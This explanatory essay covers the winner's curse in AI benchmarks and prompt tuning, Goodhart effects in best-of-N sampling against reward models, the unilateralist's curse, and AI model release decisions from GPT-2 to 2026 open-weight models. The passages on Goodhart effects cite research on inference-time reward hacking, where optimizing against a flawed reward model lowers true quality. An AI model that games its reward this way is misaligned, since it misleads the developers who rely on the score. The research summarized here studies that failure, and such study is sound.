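Leaderboards rank AI systems by how well they do on a fixed set of tasks. A different set of tasks of the same kind would give slightly different scores, so the system in first place is probably there partly because these tasks happened to suit it. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. In a snapshot of 173 systems from February 2026, two tied for first place at 79.2 percent. Correcting for luck lowered both scores by 0.9 points.

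They could not rerun the contest with new tasks, so they simulated reruns with the old ones. They drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, ranked all the systems on that draw, and noted how far the winner's score exceeded that system's score on all 500. They averaged this excess over 5,000 draws, then scaled it down because scores on fewer tasks are noisier. The usual method draws 500 tasks each time, but it is unreliable when systems are nearly tied, because it treats small chance gaps in the original scores as real. Smaller draws add enough noise to outweigh those gaps. Every system is scored on the same tasks in each draw, so the method also accounts for errors that the systems share.

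To check the correction, Xu and colleagues randomly split the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks in half, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. On average, the winner's two scores differed by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. These errors are larger than they would be on a full benchmark, because scores based on half the tasks are noisier.

A cut of 0.9 points matters because the margins at the top are just as small. The highest score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. In the random draws, each of the tied leaders came first about 30 percent of the time, and the system in third place came first 26 percent of the time. The researchers put systems with overlapping ranges of plausible ranks in the same tier. When the ranges covered 80 percent of the draws, the top tier held 13 of the 173 systems.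 When they covered 99 percent, it held 29.

This correction deals only with luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. Developers can also inflate a score by using benchmark questions to tune a system, for example by trying many prompts and reporting the best result. Yang Xu, Jiefu Zhang and colleagues tested this on maths and law questions in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026). The best prompt scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference figure, depending on the subject and the tuning method.

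Most of that gap seems to come from the choice of reference rather than from a winner's curse. The reference is the expected score of a rule that picks from the shortlisted prompts almost at random. It gives a prompt that scores 40 percent only about 5 percent more weight than one that scores 35, so the best prompt should beat it. When the researchers compared the best prompt's reported score with a fresh-data target for that same prompt, the average error was only 0.22 points.

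*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) provides cleaner evidence that tuning can inflate scores badly. Hu and Tang had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite only if it scored better on a small set of questions. They then tested the final instructions on 600 questions not used for selection. With 16 selection questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than on the 600. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

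In one test, a model started with instructions that were already good and used 16 questions to choose among rewrites of them. Its accuracy appeared to rise by 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another, but its real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and did not change on the second. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not improve the final results. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, though a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

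Fresh data helps only if it shows directly how the chosen option performs. When a government uses an algorithm to assign refugees to cities, nobody sees how the same refugee would have done in another city, so researchers use a statistical model to predict it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin simulated this problem in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) so that no assignment could beat a random one. Using the standard evaluation, they still estimated employment gains of around 60 percent.

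They also proved that such false gains can appear even when researchers use separate data to choose a policy and to evaluate it. If the predictions are systematically wrong, a second model trained on new data can repeat the errors that made the policy look good. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation. The real refugee programmes may still work, and the researchers behind one of them have since developed estimates that do not depend on a model.

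### When harder selection backfires

An option can be worse than it looked and still be better than the alternatives. Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, suggests that selecting harder might produce worse results, which is a more serious danger. The mildest form, regressional Goodhart, is the same as the optimizer's curse. The measure equals the true value plus noise, so anyone who selects for a high measure also selects for noise.

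AI developers run into the optimizer's curse when they use a reward model, which is trained to predict how people would rate an answer. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The winning score overstates the answer's quality, and the overstatement grows with N.

If the errors are normal and independent of quality, however, the chosen option's quality also keeps rising as N grows. By the shrinkage formula, each extra point of score corresponds to α extra points of quality on average. If α is 0.2 and a larger N raises the winning score by 10 points, a developer who expected quality to rise by 10 will be disappointed but still gain 2 on average.

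Choosing options with higher scores makes the true result worse only when the scores contain certain kinds of error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that even a large error is harmless if it is the same for every answer, because the ranking stays correct. Long-tailed errors are more dangerous, since the highest scores may then come mostly from huge errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when errors are normally distributed, but shows that when they follow a power law, where enormous errors are rare but not negligible, pushing the measure higher can reduce what it was meant to track.

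Errors can also depend on quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives an example where the errors are unbiased and thin-tailed but affect only middling options, so the very highest scores go to those options instead of excellent ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat the tails as more important. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when quality and error both have thin tails, and their example where quality actually declines has long-tailed errors.

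Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI reported such a decline in 2022. As they selected harder with a small reward model, quality first rose and then fell, as judged by a larger reward model used in place of people. *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes this to dependence between error and quality, because the reward models it tested had thin tails. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists this rise and fall as one of four possible patterns. Quality may also rise throughout, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a rise and then a fall on school maths problems.

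Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) found both disappointment and decline when they applied best-of-N sampling to simulated robots. At each step, a control model proposed up to 75 movements, and a predictor with deliberate errors picked the one that looked best. Across 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised the share of attempts completed safely from 43.8 to 47.0 percent. An error-free predictor would have raised it to 49.8 percent, so the flawed predictor achieved about half of the possible gain.

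More candidates made results worse on some tasks, which the researchers singled out because they showed the problem. In one group of human-safety tasks, safe completion fell from 82 to 70 percent as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75. Screening out movements that the predictor rated as unsafe would not have solved this, because with more candidates the chosen movement was more often an unsafe one that the predictor had rated as safe. Choosing at random among the candidates, with better odds for higher scores, raised safe completion across all 60 tasks from 47.8 to 52.2 percent for one type of error, but only from 44.5 to 45.8 percent for another.

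## Why the most optimistic actor goes ahead

If several people all want what is best for everyone, and each can take an action alone, it happens as soon as one of them judges it worthwhile, even if all the others think it is a mistake. The person who goes ahead is the one with the most favourable estimate, which, like a winning bidder's, is probably too high. Harmful initiatives therefore go ahead too often, a problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

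One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done this in the mid-19th century. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. An oil firm that overbids has a reason to learn because it loses its own money, whereas most of the damage from Austin's mistake fell on his neighbours.

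The model is simple. Each of N actors estimates the value of an initiative, whose true value is V. Each estimate equals V plus an independent chance error, and F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. An actor holds back if the estimate is below zero, which happens with probability F(−V). All of them hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so the probability that somebody goes ahead is

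1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose the initiative is harmful, with V = −1, and the actors' errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor would mistakenly go ahead 16 percent of the time. The probability that at least one goes ahead is 49.9 percent with four actors and 58 percent with five. With 20, the number of countries that could cool the planet alone in one of the paper's hypothetical cases, it is 97 percent. The average of the estimates becomes more accurate as the group grows, but whether the initiative goes ahead depends only on the highest. If all 20 relied on the same flawed report, though, they would be no more likely to go ahead than a single actor.

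The bias reverses when any one actor can block an initiative. If V = +1 and five actors must all agree, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one will wrongly refuse. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council has this power, although many of their vetoes reflect national interest more than honest misjudgment of the common good.

### Three ways to lift the curse

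Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity. People who could act or block alone should become less willing to do so, just enough that if everyone followed the principle, initiatives would go ahead neither too often nor too rarely. Their paper describes three ways to follow it.

The most obvious remedy is for the actors to pool their information and reasoning. But they may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree after talking. Sometimes they disagree about whether to release information, and sharing it widely enough to discuss it properly would amount to releasing it.

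An actor who can't consult anyone can still reason like a careful bidder shading a bid. The actor should ask what the initiative is worth assuming that everyone else has decided against it, because only then does the actor's choice matter. In the paper's example, true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and true values average zero. A lone actor should go ahead on any estimate above 0. With two actors the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it rises to 1. Shrinkage alone would reduce an estimate of 1 to an expected value of 0.5, and assuming that the three others held back reduces it to 0. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often do this calculation, because it requires knowing how many others could act and how large everyone's errors are.

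The remaining way is for actors to keep their own opinions but defer in what they do. They can follow a law, hold a vote or let one named person decide. The paper's deliberately silly example is to let the tallest person decide, which removes the bias because height is unrelated to optimism. The table compares these methods for five actors, using the same assumptions as the example.

| How the five actors decide | Harmful initiative (V = −1) goes ahead | Good initiative (V = +1) goes ahead |
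|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any estimate above 0 | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| One named actor decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All act on the average estimate | 1% | 99% |

A vote does almost as well as full pooling and requires much less of the voters. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when a large group agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. National laws help less when an initiative affects the whole world, because the most permissive country, like the most optimistic actor, then determines whether it goes ahead.

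It is also unclear who should vote. Limiting the vote to those able to act excludes everyone else the action would affect. It can also exclude people who never developed the ability because they thought using it would be wrong, which would bias the vote towards going ahead.

### Are mavericks usually right?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking was wrong, so he would have kept them secret if he had imagined a vote among those colleagues and followed the result.

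*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this concession much further. It adds Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, to the list of people who did good by defying those around them. It argues that dissenters already face punishment, tribal loyalty and the difficulty of finding a better way to do things, so a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, the post recommends arguing about the specific harm.

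Most of these examples don't fit the model. A commenter on the post pointed out that the model assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good, but many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers exposed. Tubman's opponents were not making an honest error about the value of freeing slaves. There is also a selection effect, because people remember the mavericks who turned out to be right.

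The post makes a better point against outright bans. Suppose harmful and good initiatives of the sizes in the table are equally common. If anyone may act, the average gain is 0.21 per initiative, compared with zero if everything is forbidden and 0.47 under a majority vote. The model therefore supports consulting others before acting, as another commenter advised ("think unilaterally, act multilaterally"), but not a habit of always saying no.

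Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* but thinks that existing institutions often limit the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. An entrepreneur with an idea that most people consider worthless will probably fail, but society gains from having many people try. The curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, in badly regulated areas, and for new technologies, where no such protection exists. Armstrong wrote that future AI would fall into all three categories.

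### GPT-2 and the people who copied it

AI researchers often have to decide whether to publish work that might help someone cause harm, a risk that philosophers call an information hazard. The AI company OpenAI faced this decision with GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In February 2019 it announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the trained model because of concerns about malicious use, and would release a much smaller one instead. The full model had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the small one had 124 million.

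According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, many machine learning researchers saw the decision as a publicity stunt that would make it harder to check OpenAI's work, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it. OpenAI knew that others could reproduce the model. It released larger versions in May and August while it studied the risks with outside partners.

In June a student named Connor Leahy announced that he had trained his own copy of the full model and would release it on 1 July. It had taken him about 200 hours, with free computing from Google. He published a long essay explaining why he thought he should release it, and asked readers to change his mind. OpenAI staff talked with him for an hour, but he was still inclined to publish. He then talked with Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI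 risk. On 13 June Leahy announced that he would keep the model private.

He still stood by most of his original argument, but he was persuaded by the point that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers would need to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before then. This is very close to the deference that Bostrom and his co-authors recommend, in which a person goes along with the group without having to agree with it.

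It was also an easy test of the principle, because Leahy's copy turned out to be poor. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) reports that it scored 43.79 on a standard test of text prediction, where lower is better and OpenAI's model scored 18.67. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest version of OpenAI's model, which was already public. He held it back anyway, partly because someone might have used it as a shortcut to a stronger model and partly because releasing it would have undermined his message.

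Other groups held back too. In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Then two master's students at Brown University released one, which made the model public despite the other groups' restraint. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained in *OpenGPT-2* that they had no previous experience in language modelling and that the training would cost about $50,000 at commercial prices. They considered release reasonable because so many others could do the same and because such models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text.

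The students may well have been right. When OpenAI released its full model in November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although one of its partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. The case shows how the decision passes to whoever is most willing, but it was not a disaster. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time, later compared forecasts of misuse to those of a trader who is right about the market but wrong about the timing. By then anyone could train a model of that class for about $20.

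### Open weights in 2025 and 2026

The same problem has since returned with much stronger models. Anyone can download the weights (the learned parameters) of an open-weight model and run or modify it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall the weights after release and that users can remove the built-in safeguards. Because there is no common standard for when release is safe, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

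Something like this happened in 2026. In the spring, the AI company Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had anything similar. In August the Chinese company Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3, which had comparable abilities. Z.ai also limited access at first to chosen security partners (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).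 Z.ai had made the weights available for anyone to download by late September.

One developer's restraint therefore causes a delay, and its length depends on how far behind the next willing developer is. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Clark (2026) observes in issue 465 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that most ideas about AI safety assume a small number of developers who control access to their models, and that powerful open-weight models remove that control.

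This doesn't prove that the release of GLM-5.3 was an instance of the curse. It was one only if the release was harmful on balance and Z.ai misjudged it while aiming at the common good. Z.ai also has commercial reasons to publish, just as Anthropic has commercial reasons to criticise a rival. There is also a serious case for openness. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power.

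Withholding a model can also delay defenders more than some attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares how quickly different groups would find a substitute. In the baseline, well-funded attackers take an average of 1.05 years and ordinary defenders take 1.43, so releasing the model helps the defenders more than these attackers. But casual attackers may have no other way to get such a model, and they gain almost its full benefit. Commey considers four policies, ranging from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, and each is best under some assumptions. Because the inputs are very uncertain, honest developers could easily reach opposite conclusions, and it takes only one who favours release for such a model to be released.

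Developers often defend a release by arguing that someone else would publish a similar model anyway. If that is true, holding back only delays publication, and the developer should ask what the delay is worth. But the argument cannot justify ignoring the curse. A developer's choice matters most when nobody else would publish for a long time, and in that case the other developers' reluctance is evidence that release is a bad idea. The argument can also become self-fulfilling if every developer publishes because it expects another to do so.

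### Do the most optimistic developers lead?

The curse suggests that the companies building the most powerful AI systems are the ones that most underestimate the danger. People who think the risk is too high decline to build such systems or never acquire the means, which leaves the optimists leading the race. This is plausible, but at least two other explanations would account for the same race.

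Competition can lead actors to go ahead even when they agree about the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that agree completely about the risk. Each improves its chance at a commercial prize by arriving earlier, but counts only its own share of the risk that its speed adds for everyone. In the model, the labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

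The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs from a scenario, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the labs would choose to race at that speed. The model therefore can't show that real labs are racing for this reason, but it does show that they could race even if they all agreed about the risk. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan also finds that if every lab published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. Real releases come later and leave things out, but the result still counts against treating publication only as a hazard.

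The other explanation is private information. Developers see unreleased models and internal test results, so a developer who is less worried than outsiders may know more. In the basic model of the curse, every actor's estimate is equally accurate. If one actor's estimate is far more accurate than the rest, the fact that it is the highest is much weaker evidence of a mistake. Inside knowledge could equally make developers more worried than everyone else.

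Each explanation implies a different remedy. Optimists might slow down if they pooled their evidence with more worried colleagues. Labs that already agree about the danger would learn nothing from pooling evidence, and would need a rule that binds all of them. If developers are less worried because they know more, they should let outsiders examine what they know.

The leading companies' statements in 2026 count against the simplest version of the claim, that they go ahead because they see no danger. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it expected abilities like the model's to spread to attackers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours caution over open weights, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wants the United States to develop more open models. In September six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed a White House accord on safety controls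 and audits, but it does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan cites Amodei among those who warn that a lab that slows down may lose its lead to a rival, a motive that sounds more like competition than optimism.

Such statements are still weak evidence about what the companies believe. A leading developer gains if all its rivals slow down, just as Atlantic stood to gain if other oil firms bid less. Restricting a product is more convincing than a speech because the company may lose sales. Optimism is also relative, so someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent can sound alarmed in public and still be far more optimistic than the people who refused to build the technology.

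To test this claim properly, researchers would need to ask people with similar expertise for their risk estimates before they decide whether to join a leading lab, then compare those who join with those who don't. Asking them afterwards would be less informative, because the job may have changed their views. If those who joined had given lower estimates, that would show that more optimistic people were more likely to join, but not that they were wrong. Public statements don't allow this comparison, so they can't be used to test the claim.
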